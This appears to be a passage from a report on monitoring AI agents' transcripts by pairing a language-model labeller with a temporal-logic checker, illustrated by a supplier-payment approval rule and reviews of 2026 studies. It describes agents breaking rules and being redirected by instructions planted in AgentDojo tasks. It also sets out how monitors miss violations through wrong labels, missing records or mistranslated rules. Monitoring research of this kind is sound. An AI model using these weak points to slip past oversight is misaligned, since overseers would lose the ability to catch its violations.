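Unless a company makes everyone use an approval system, some approvals and withdrawals will exist only as messages. A program can't reliably recognise those, but it can add up payments and track whether an approval is in force over a transcript of any length. A combined monitor therefore uses a labeller, usually a language model, to mark which basic facts hold at each step of the transcript, and a program to check the rule over those labels.

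### The four steps

Alamdari and colleagues call their design TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It works like this:

1. Someone translates the rule into a formula. This happens once per rule, not once per transcript.
2. The labeller reads each step and lists the facts from the formula that hold there, such as "approval of Northgate".
3. The program updates its record of what the rule still requires.
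4. The program reports a verdict and the events that led to it.

Code can label payments, but labeling approvals often requires a language model. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 customer-service transcripts from the τ-bench benchmark. None of the benchmark's 26 tools recorded approvals, but in 52.5% of the transcripts the user explicitly gave permission in a message before the agent changed anything.

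Simple code also mislabels events. Kekatos and colleagues at first searched for approvals using text strings that included "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

A labeller sometimes needs earlier text too, for example to recognise that "the Leeds people" means Northgate. Reading each step alone keeps the input short but loses this information, while reading the whole history at every step brings back the problems of long inputs. A list of suppliers with their locations and nicknames would help and add little text.

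### Order and time in symbols

The formulas use letters for facts and a few operators for logic and time.

| Symbol | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬q | not q | q does not hold at this step. |
| q ∧ r | q and r | Both hold. |
| q → r | if q, then r | r holds whenever q does. |
| G q | always q | q holds now and at every later step. |
| F q | eventually q | q holds now or at some later step. |
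| q W r | q unless r | q holds at every step before the first r. If r never comes, q holds for ever. |
| q S r | q since r | r held now or earlier, and q has held at every step after that. |

*Offline Trace Checking of Quantitative Properties of Service-Based Applications* (2014) calls W "weak until". The ordinary "until" operator also requires r to happen eventually, so with it the Northgate rule would require someone to approve Northgate even if the agent never paid it.

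### The Northgate rule, event by event

Let p be a payment that takes Northgate's 24-hour total above $10,000, a an approval of Northgate by someone other than the requester, and w a withdrawal of that approval. The rule is:

(¬p W a) ∧ G(w → (¬p W a))

The agent must not make an over-limit payment without prior approval. If the approval is withdrawn, the agent needs a new one before it can make any further over-limit payment.

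The program checks the rule by progression. After each event, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the transcript must satisfy. Two equations do most of the work:

progress(q W r) = progress(r) or (progress(q) and (q W r))

progress(G q) = progress(q) and G q

H, for "hold", stands for ¬p W a. An approval makes H true, so H drops out of the formula. An over-limit payment makes H false, and any other event leaves it unchanged. G(w → H) always stays in the formula, and each withdrawal adds H back as a separate condition.

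| Event | Label | What the rule still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | H ∧ G(w → H) |
| Monday 09:10, Priya approves Northgate | a | G(w → H) |
| Monday 10:00, the agent pays $6,000 | none | G(w → H) |
| Monday 16:30, Priya withdraws her approval | w | H ∧ G(w → H) |
| Tuesday 08:20, the agent pays $5,000 | p | false |

At the last step there is no approval, and ¬p is false because the payment is over the limit. The first equation gives "false or (false and H)", which is false. Since one false part makes the whole formula false, the program reports a violation. If Priya had approved Northgate again at 08:00, H would no longer have been in the formula and the payment would have complied.

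Until a violation occurs, the formula only switches between two forms. The thousands of unrelated tool calls have none of the three labels, so they don't change the formula. The 180,000 tokens between the withdrawal and the second payment therefore don't make the program's task harder. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also uses progression, and notes that the computation needed to check each event doesn't depend on the length of the transcript.

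TRAC explains its verdict by listing every event that changed the formula. In this example, it lists the approval, the withdrawal and the second payment, which was $5,000. It omits the $6,000 payment because that payment left the formula unchanged, so a reviewer would not see why the $5,000 payment was over the limit. The code that adds up the payments should therefore list the ones it counted.

Once the formula is false, it stays false, and the program can't detect further violations. Alamdari and colleagues have a second version that restarts with the original formula after each verdict. Restarting works for the Northgate rule because a violation can occur only when no approval is in force, which is what the original formula assumes at the start. It works less well for a limit of three password resets, because the program would flag the fourth reset, start counting again, and allow the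 next three.

### Sums, suppliers and people

The label p depends on the 24-hour total, which ordinary code has to compute. The code can keep a running total for each supplier and drop payments more than 24 hours old.

Xiao and colleagues keep such totals outside the formula, which receives only the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is the total above the limit?" If their monitor blocks a call, it also removes that call from the totals. Otherwise, a refused $5,000 payment to Northgate would still be included in the total when the monitor checks the next payment, even though no money was sent.

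The program must also check that the approval and the payment are for the same supplier, or an approval of Northfield would allow a payment to Northgate. It can keep a separate copy of the formula for each supplier. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language for agents that collects the relevant names from a transcript and checks the rule separately for each one.

The requester is harder to handle because, when Priya approves Northgate on Monday morning, nobody knows who will request Tuesday's payment. The labeller therefore can't yet determine whether she is "someone other than the requester". The program should store her name and compare it with that of the requester, Tom, when the payment comes.

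Metric first-order temporal logic can state all of this in one formula. "First-order" means that the formula has variables for things such as people and suppliers, and "metric" means that its operators can have time limits. With total(s) for the amount paid to supplier s in the last 24 hours, the rule becomes:

G ∀r ∀s [pays(r, s) ∧ total(s) > 10,000 → ∃q (q ≠ r ∧ (¬withdraws(q, s) S approves(q, s)))]

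The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". So whenever requester r has the agent pay supplier s and the total is above $10,000, there must be another person, q, who approved s and hasn't withdrawn that approval since.

*Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) added sums, counts and averages to this logic. Its opening example, which is very close to Northgate's total, is a rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. The monitor returns both a verdict and the values that break the rule, so it could identify Northgate and Tom.

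Their logic also treats facts as a set, so identical facts count only once. In their example, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on one day and another 3 three days later, and the total comes to 12 instead of 15. Two payments of $6,000 to Northgate could likewise count as $6,000 and never reach the limit. Giving every payment a unique number prevents this.

Timing errors can be just as hard to notice. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one tool call often makes several facts true at once. If the program treats them as successive events and advances its clock for each, its time windows drift.

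Even this logic cannot express some conditions. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues show that no single formula can express whether a chain of links connects two points when the network can be of any size. One example is a ban on paying companies that the requester owns through other companies. Ordinary code can follow the chain of ownership and pass the result to the formula.

### What the program guarantees

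Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller never assigns a wrong label and never omits a relevant one. Under that condition, if TRAC reports that a transcript has "violated" or "satisfied" the formula, nothing that happens later could make that verdict wrong.

The theorem covers the method, but a program that implements it could still contain a bug. Computer-checked proofs can rule that out. *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues, 2020) presents a working monitor, verified this way, for a rule language that includes sums and time windows.

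A sound program may not report a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Suppose one rule requires the agent to notify a supplier eventually and another forbids it from ever contacting that supplier. No transcript can satisfy both, but progression leaves the combined formula unchanged as long as the agent does neither. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases are rare in practice. Xiao and colleagues look for conflicts between rules before the monitor runs, which would catch this conflict.

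### One wrong label

The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the labeller is perfect. Suppose the labeller's only mistake is failing to recognise Priya's message about the Leeds people as a withdrawal.

| Event | Correct label | Rule afterwards | Label given | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | a | G(w → H) | a | G(w → H) |
| First payment | none | G(w → H) | none | G(w → H) |
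| Withdrawal | w | H ∧ G(w → H) | none | G(w → H) |
| Second payment | p | false | p | G(w → H) |

The program applies the formula correctly but still misses the violation. It will also accept every later over-limit payment to Northgate until the labeller recognises another withdrawal.

A false approval can do as much damage as a missed withdrawal, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps, as it does for false alarms. Suppose the transcript has 2,000 evenly spaced steps, so that about 720 fall between the withdrawal and the second payment. If the labeller wrongly marks an approval of Northgate at one step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval in that stretch is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51%.

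False approvals are fairly easy to find. A transcript contains few approval labels, so a second model or a person can check every one. False alarms are even easier to find because the program's explanation points to the records that caused them. Missed withdrawals are harder to find because they could be anywhere in the transcript.

A labeller can also mark a label as uncertain. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. An uncertain label can lead only to a "presumably" verdict. The company then decides whether a presumed violation should block the action or go to a person for review.

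### Rules that a finished transcript can't settle

The Northgate rule never becomes permanently satisfied, because the agent could always break it later. But if the formula hasn't become false by the end of a finished transcript, the agent has complied.

By contrast, no event can break the rule "the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice", written G(invoice → F paid). Each valid invoice adds the requirement F paid, which remains until the agent pays.

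The best remedy for an "eventually" rule is a deadline, because a rule such as "pay within 30 days" has a definite date after which an unpaid invoice breaks it. If the company doesn't want a deadline, it can choose a point at which to stop waiting. Elkoussy and Perez leave "eventually" rules out of live checks and apply them to the completed transcript. Xiao and colleagues remind the agent of unfinished duties when its session ends, and count any that remain as violations. Counting them then would cause false alarms if another agent normally pays the invoice the next morning.

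If two invoices arrive and the formula has a single symbol for "paid", one payment satisfies the requirement for both. The program needs a separate copy of the formula for each invoice and has to match each payment to the right one.

### Translating the rule

The program applies the formula exactly, including any mistake in it. A language model can translate the rule into a draft formula, but the draft needs checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this translation the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Describing a whole planning problem is a different task from translating one rule, so these figures are a reason for caution but don't estimate how often models would translate rules like Northgate's correctly.

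Xiao and colleagues make the task easier by having the model fill in templates with conditions from a fixed list. Their system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. This review is practical for a company because one formula applies to thousands of transcripts.

A formula can also fail unnoticed because it applies to nothing. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses written from English access rules and found that 12 covered no possible request. One clause restricted private receivers of documents who were registered, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. Other clauses, written as a deliberate test, used everyday words instead of the system's names. A payment rule would fail the same way if it referred to "vendor payments" but the tool was called "pay_supplier".

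The Northgate log and its three compliant variants make a good test. A correct formula must flag the original and pass all three variants.

A formula that passes the tests may still settle questions that the English rule left open. Suppose Priya and a second manager both approve Northgate, and only Priya withdraws. Her withdrawal cancels both approvals in the version with single letters, but only her own in the version with variables. Both versions give the right verdict on the four test logs, so someone has to decide which one the company means. The same person should decide whether payments exactly 24 hours apart count together.

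### What resists a formula

Vague words are the least serious problem, because a formula can include them as labels. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that must greet the customer warmly before any further conversation. A program can check that the greeting came first, but a model or a person still has to decide whether it was warm.

Intent is harder to check because a transcript doesn't always record the reasons for actions. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) analyses rules that allow an action only for a certain purpose. An auditor compares the log with everything that someone pursuing that purpose might have done. If nothing matches, the person broke the rule, but a match doesn't prove that they obeyed it. Suppose an agent may read suppliers' bank details only to pay them. If it reads all 40 suppliers' details when only one payment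 is due, it has almost certainly broken the rule. If it reads only Northgate's and then pays Northgate, it has acted as a compliant agent would, but it may also have had another reason for reading them.

A company can often avoid having to judge intent by writing the rule about actions. In one case from Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, a medical aircraft carries ammunition under a protective marking. Whether this is the war crime of perfidy depends on intent, which a monitor can't establish, so their system blocks the flight based on its marking, cargo and route.

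The program checks only the conditions written into the formula, so it misses any that nobody thought of. Suppose Northgate's bank account changes between Priya's approval and the payment. The rule doesn't mention bank accounts and the labeller has no label for them, so the program reports compliance. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to identify every fact that needs a label.

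### Dividing the work

A workable way to divide the task is to have code check facts recorded in fixed fields, a model label facts that a message states clearly enough for most careful readers to agree on, and a person decide the rest.

| Condition | Who should check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to one supplier total more than $10,000 in 24 hours | Code | The amounts, times and supplier numbers are in fixed fields. |
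| The approver is not the requester | Code, if both have account numbers | It only has to compare two values. |
| The approval is still in force | Code, using labels | It has to track the order of events. |
| A message approves or withdraws approval of a supplier | Model | People word such messages in many ways. |
| "The Leeds people" means Northgate | Model, with a supplier list | The link depends on context. |
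| Tom decided on the payment, but Priya submitted it | Person, when writing the rule | The policy doesn't say who the requester is. |
| An emergency justified the payment | Person | It is a judgement about reasons and consequences. |

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) builds a similar division into its rule language. A program decides "objective" conditions from the log, and people decide "subjective" ones, such as whether one purpose falls under another. The program checks as much of a policy as the log allows and outputs the part that still needs checking. The language could express every clause about sending information in the US health-privacy rule, so real regulations can be divided this way.

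*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classified 74% of the safety and security requirements in the policies of three agent benchmarks as enforceable by code, often by simple means such as checking a tool's inputs or requiring the user to confirm. The share could differ in a real company, since a language model wrote one of the three policies and the researchers classified the requirements using their own judgement.

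Running the program first also makes the model's task easier. If the program finds that only Northgate's payments went over the limit, the model can look for messages that approve Northgate or withdraw approval before Tuesday at 08:20, instead of looking for anything suspicious in half a million tokens.

A one-pass monitor should still run alongside the program. It is a reasonable choice for short transcripts, for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and for rules about tone, where a formula adds little. It can also look for problems that no rule covers, such as the changed bank account. When a person confirms such a problem, the company can add a label and a formula so that the program checks for it from then on.

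## How combined monitors have performed in tests

Four studies from 2026 tested parts of this design, but none tested all of it on the same transcripts. Alamdari and colleagues prepared the formulas themselves and used language models as labellers. Kekatos and colleagues labelled events with keywords. *NOMOS*, by Yu, Kim and Choi, used a language model to turn written policies into rules, which ordinary code then applied. Elkoussy and Perez used a program to generate their rules and studied how agents react when a monitor blocks a call.

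### A model judge against a labeller and a program

Alamdari and colleagues ran agents in three text simulations and told them to follow a list of rules, which they sometimes broke.

| Simulation | Agent's job | Rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---:|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages | 27 | Deliver package 3 before package 2. |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | Examine an item right after taking it. |
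| ScienceWorld | Use a thermometer | 5 | Measure substance B before putting it in a box. |

Four kinds of monitor then had to find every violation in the logs. The first was a one-pass judge with only the log and the rules. The second also had one to three examples for each rule. The third had those examples and a list of the facts true at each step, with instructions to treat the list as correct. The fourth was TRAC, in the version that restarts after each verdict, with a language model as its labeller. The same models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as judges and labellers.

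Over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three simulations. Even with a small labeller, it beat the largest models used as judges. The paper reports the F1 scores only in a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the margins.

The list of correct facts didn't reliably improve the judges' scores, probably because the judges still had to combine the facts. In the truck simulation, for example, each of the 12 packages may go into a truck at most once, so the judge has to remember which ones the agent has loaded while applying 15 other rules. As in the tests with random events, a judge with room to take notes might have done better.

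The answer key also favoured TRAC, because Alamdari and colleagues produced it by running TRAC's own program and formulas on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose them by reading a rule differently from the formula. For example, one TextWorld rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps, and the violation counts at the fourth step. A judge that flags the agent when it takes the knife has noticed the right problem but gets no credit. The test also couldn't detect a mistranslated rule, because the answer key would contain the same mistake.

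The table shows how accurately each model labelled individual facts.

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Six very different models scored within two points of each other on the trucks task, so the task, not the models, probably explains the scores. Whether part of a truck is free depends on earlier loading, but the labelling prompt asks about the current action. TRAC still came first on this task, possibly because many of the wrong labels didn't change any verdict.

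Accuracy can be as misleading for labellers as for monitors. If the Northgate transcript has 2,000 steps, and a labeller decides at each step whether there was an approval and whether there was a withdrawal, it makes 4,000 decisions. A labeller that never marked anything would be right in 3,998 of them, or 99.95%, but would miss both the approval and the withdrawal. A company should instead measure how many real approvals and withdrawals its labeller finds, and how many it marks that never happened.

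### Replaying recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues replayed GPT-4o's recorded runs from AgentDojo through MonPoly, a monitor that checks formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office tasks involving emails and documents that contain planted instructions meant to redirect them. MonPoly applied five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out, or changing settings and devices.

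The table shows the results by type of task. The last column follows from the other two.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 59% |
| Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% | 74% |
| Email, files and calendar | 62.9% | 21.7% | 71% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 53% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% | 70% |

In banking, MonPoly flagged 19 of the 24 ordinary runs as well as nearly all the attacks, so it barely separated the two groups.

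The cause was missing information about approvals. An AgentDojo user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve particular actions, and none of the 68 tools records approvals. The condition "there was an earlier approval" was therefore never true, and each rule became a ban on one kind of action. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. Most banking runs broke the ban because sending money is a normal part of banking tasks.

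MonPoly itself seems to have worked correctly. It flagged 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from mostly harmless-looking steps. Two other monitoring programs flagged the same 347, and one of them uses an algorithm with a computer-checked proof of correctness.

Results improved when a rule could use facts that the transcripts contained. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to flag only transfers to someone who had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's records. The share of successful banking attacks it flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, while the share of ordinary runs it flagged fell much further, from 44.0% to 24.0%. The second drop is based on only 25 runs, with the number flagged falling from 11 to 6, but the change also removed 75 flags in 700 ordinary banking runs by many different models. It could not add any flags, because the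 old rule already flagged everything that the new one does.

### What the record has to contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose that developers record twelve fields for every event. The table shows what these might contain for Northgate's first payment.

| Fields | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Monday 10:00 |
| Actor, tool, action | Purchasing agent, "pay_supplier", payment |
| Object, recipient | The invoice, Northgate |
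| Source | The supplier register, where the agent found the account details |
| Approval number | The number of Priya's approval |
| Session number | The session in which Tom asked for the payment |
| State before, state after | $0 and $6,000 paid to Northgate in the past 24 hours |
| Trust domain | The company's own payment system |

The three public collections examined lack timestamps, approval numbers, session numbers, states and trust domains. Adding these fields should take little work, because the software running the agent has the information when it makes the call. Checking the Northgate rule would also require the amount and the requester's name, which aren't among the twelve fields.

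A field for approvals stays empty unless someone has a chance to approve the payment, so the agent has to propose it and wait for an answer, as the customer-service agents in τ-bench do before changing a booking. The record must also be trustworthy, because a program will accept false entries too.

Kekatos and colleagues tested MonPoly on 1,400 artificial transcripts, including cases just inside and just outside a time limit. The transcripts contained all the information the rules needed, and MonPoly gave the right verdict on every one. Because the researchers wrote both the rules and the transcripts, this shows that MonPoly applies time limits correctly, but not that the rules would catch real violations.

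### From a written policy to working rules

In NOMOS, a language model reads a written policy clause by clause and proposes rules, choosing each condition from a list that people have already programmed. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that most attempts agree on. Ordinary code then checks that each rule can work and applies those that pass to the agent's calls, without using a language model.

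Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The other sections may contain only background, but the program won't enforce any requirements they do contain.

Many of the proposed rules were unusable. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 airline candidates and 13% of the 53 retail candidates. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a ban on all tools until the agent had done so, including the two tools for looking up a customer's identity, so the agent could never have used any of them. In a separate run with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

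A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on old transcripts, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A company could test a new Northgate rule the same way on last month's payments.

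The automatic airline rules were also compared with a hand-written set and a set from a frontier model. Agents attempted each of the 50 tasks five times.

| Rules | Number enforced | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Automatic, Gemma 4 26B | 10 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Hand-written | 16 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Automatic, frontier model | 14 | 46.4% | 30.0% |

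Average success was 4.8 points higher with Gemma's rules than with the hand-written ones, the only statistically significant difference between the three rule sets. With 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference elsewhere.

These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show which rules enforced the policy best. The hand-written rules may have lowered task completion by preventing more violations or by refusing more permitted actions. Yu and colleagues couldn't fairly score compliance under the hand-written rules because they also used those rules to identify violations.

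The frontier model's rules needed checking too. One of its 15 rules required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any of the airline's 14 tools, but the airline had no authentication tool. NOMOS dropped this rule when it loaded the rules.

Gemma's automatic rules would have refused 228 of the 234 calls by unmonitored airline agents that a hand-written answer key marked as violations (97% recall), and 153 of 190 by retail agents (81%). Precision was 100% for airline and 96% for retail. These are good results, but the automatic rules and the answer key sometimes used the same programmed conditions, so they could share mistakes.

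### A judge and a program on the same calls

To check their answer key, Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 160 calls that changed a booking or an order. For each call, the model received the conversation up to that point and the policy clauses that the hand-written rules covered. It gave a verdict on 159 calls and disagreed with the answer key on 77 of them. The researchers then checked the transcripts to find out why.

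| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---:|
| The policy allowed more than one reading, or the program didn't implement part of a clause | 43 |
| The model was wrong about a fact in the transcript | 30 |
| The program missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Some of the model's mistakes involved dates and times. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but in four cases the model treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old. In seven others, it flagged a cabin change because nobody had verified whether the customer had already taken a flight, although every flight was still in the future. A program can check both conditions by comparing dates and times.

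The counts don't give normal error rates because the sample deliberately contained many violations and the researchers examined only the disagreements. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. Still, this comparison is useful alongside the one by Alamdari and colleagues because it uses rules from a realistic policy and the researchers checked disputed facts against the transcripts.

The largest group of disagreements, 24 of the 43 cases, concerned whether a customer who says "yes" to several changes has confirmed all of them or only the first. The program required a new confirmation for each change, while the model accepted one for the whole list. This difference in reading the rule had little to do with the model's ability, but it changed the measured violation rate of unmonitored airline agents from 66.3% under the program's reading to 36.8% under the model's.

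### Blocking violating calls

When NOMOS blocks a call, it gives the agent an error message naming the rule, and the agent can try something else. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 26B as the agent, under the stricter reading of the confirmation rule.

| | Airline, no blocking | Airline, blocking | Retail, no blocking | Retail, blocking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes per conversation | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
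| Violations per conversation | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Share of changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Airline agents made far fewer changes when NOMOS could block them, so part of the drop in violations came from doing less. They still completed more tasks, probably because a forbidden cancellation or booking change often makes the task fail. Retail agents were almost as active as they were without blocking, so their lower violation rate is clearer evidence that blocking improved what they did.

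The retail gain in the last row depends on how the confirmation rule is read. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the gain shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7, which could be chance. The airline gain is significant under both readings.

Yu and colleagues also built a blocking monitor in which a language model read the dialogue before every change. On the airline tasks, the success rate was 47.2% with this monitor and 47.6% with the program. The monitor made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer. With a local model as the monitor, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the program. On short conversations, a language model can match the program in task success, but the result depends on which model does the monitoring. This comparison didn't cover violations.

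Blocking can also stop legitimate work. For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy meant to keep agents from following planted instructions. The resulting rules let an agent write only to people and channels the user had named, and open only links the user had given. No attack succeeded, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Normal Slack work often requires the agent to use something it finds while reading, such as an article a colleague posted. A rule that only lets an agent pay suppliers named in the user's request would similarly block payment of most invoices that arrive by email.

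How the monitor responds to a violation matters too. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models artificial tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls in a prescribed order. They compared three settings:

- The monitor only scored the finished run.
- The monitor blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but allowed the same call if the agent repeated it.
- The monitor blocked violating calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

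The score was the weighted share of rules that the agent followed. The average across the seven models was 76% without blocking, 85% with warnings, and 75% when the monitor could end the run. Warnings raised the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of two that already scored well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 60% to 87%.

Ending the run gave the lowest score for three models according to the paper's table, or four according to its text. A stopped agent can't correct its mistake or finish the remaining steps. In a real system, stopping can also leave a job half done, for example when the agent has cancelled an old order but not yet placed the new one. A monitor may therefore need to undo earlier actions or escalate the case to a person.

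The same experiment shows why checking an agent's final answer isn't enough. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

A monitor can also try to prevent violations before the agent attempts them. Alamdari and colleagues had TRAC estimate the risk of a violation in the next three steps by generating several possible continuations. If the risk was high, the system reminded the agent of the rule, chose the safest of five alternatives, or let a model following only the rules choose the action. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every agent in every simulation, without a significant loss in task performance.

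### Where the errors arise

The main source of error differed between the studies, largely because of what each one left out. In the audit of the three simulations, TRAC could make only labelling errors. In the AgentDojo replay, the missing approvals were the main source of error. In NOMOS, it was missing rules, and code read most of the facts from structured tool results.

Yu and colleagues found 40 retail violations that occurred despite blocking. Of these, 26 broke clauses for which NOMOS had no rule, and another 13 occurred because its confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. Three new rules and one extra tool name would address all 39, but better labels would not have prevented any of them.

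A comparison of automatic and hand-written rules can miss translation errors that appear in both. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but lets these customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. Both sets of rules blocked cabin changes too. The researchers found the mistake only when they had a language model review individual refusals, which is another reason to keep a model judge alongside the program.

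Labelling errors can be large even when a program does the labelling. Kekatos and colleagues' faulty search for "ack" affected 595 calls, and each false match switched off the rules for the rest of that run. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the share of Slack attacks that MonPoly flagged from 40.3% to 63.9%.

These errors also differ in how widely they spread and how a company can find them.

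| Source of error | What it affects | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule for a clause | Every violation of that clause | Compare the rules with the policy, clause by clause. |
| Wrong translation | Every case in which the wrong part matters | Replay the rule on old transcripts and review what it flags. |
| Missing records | Every rule that needs the missing fact | Check that each fact in the formula appears in real transcripts. |
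| Wrong label | Usually individual transcripts | Have people label a sample, including steps the labeller left unmarked. |
| Ambiguous policy | Every case in which the readings differ | Ask the policy's owner to decide such cases. |

A company only needs to correct a missing or mistranslated rule once, but it needs to keep checking for labelling errors because every new transcript can contain wording that the labeller hasn't seen before.

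### Much shorter transcripts than Northgate's

None of these studies was designed to test combined monitors on transcripts above 100,000 tokens. Delivering 20 packages takes at least 60 actions plus the driving, which comes to perhaps a few thousand tokens. Elkoussy and Perez allowed at most 60 tool calls per run. In the NOMOS tests, two conversations exceeded the agent's 131,000-token limit, and the program blocked all 82 changes the agents attempted in them. But those conversations ran that long by accident, and no language model was labelling events.

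MonPoly is fast enough for much longer transcripts. In speed tests by Kekatos and colleagues, it processed at least 52,000 events per second, so it could check the 2,000 steps of the Northgate transcript in a fraction of a second.

The labeller is the larger source of uncertainty. Most models reached 98% accuracy in TextWorld and ScienceWorld. At that rate, a labeller would make about 80 mistakes in 4,000 decisions about approvals and withdrawals. It could make far fewer, because most steps in a coding log look nothing like an approval. But if it wrongly recorded even one approval at the wrong moment, the monitor could miss the violation. The good results on short logs therefore don't show that a combined monitor would catch the Northgate payment in a log of half a million tokens.
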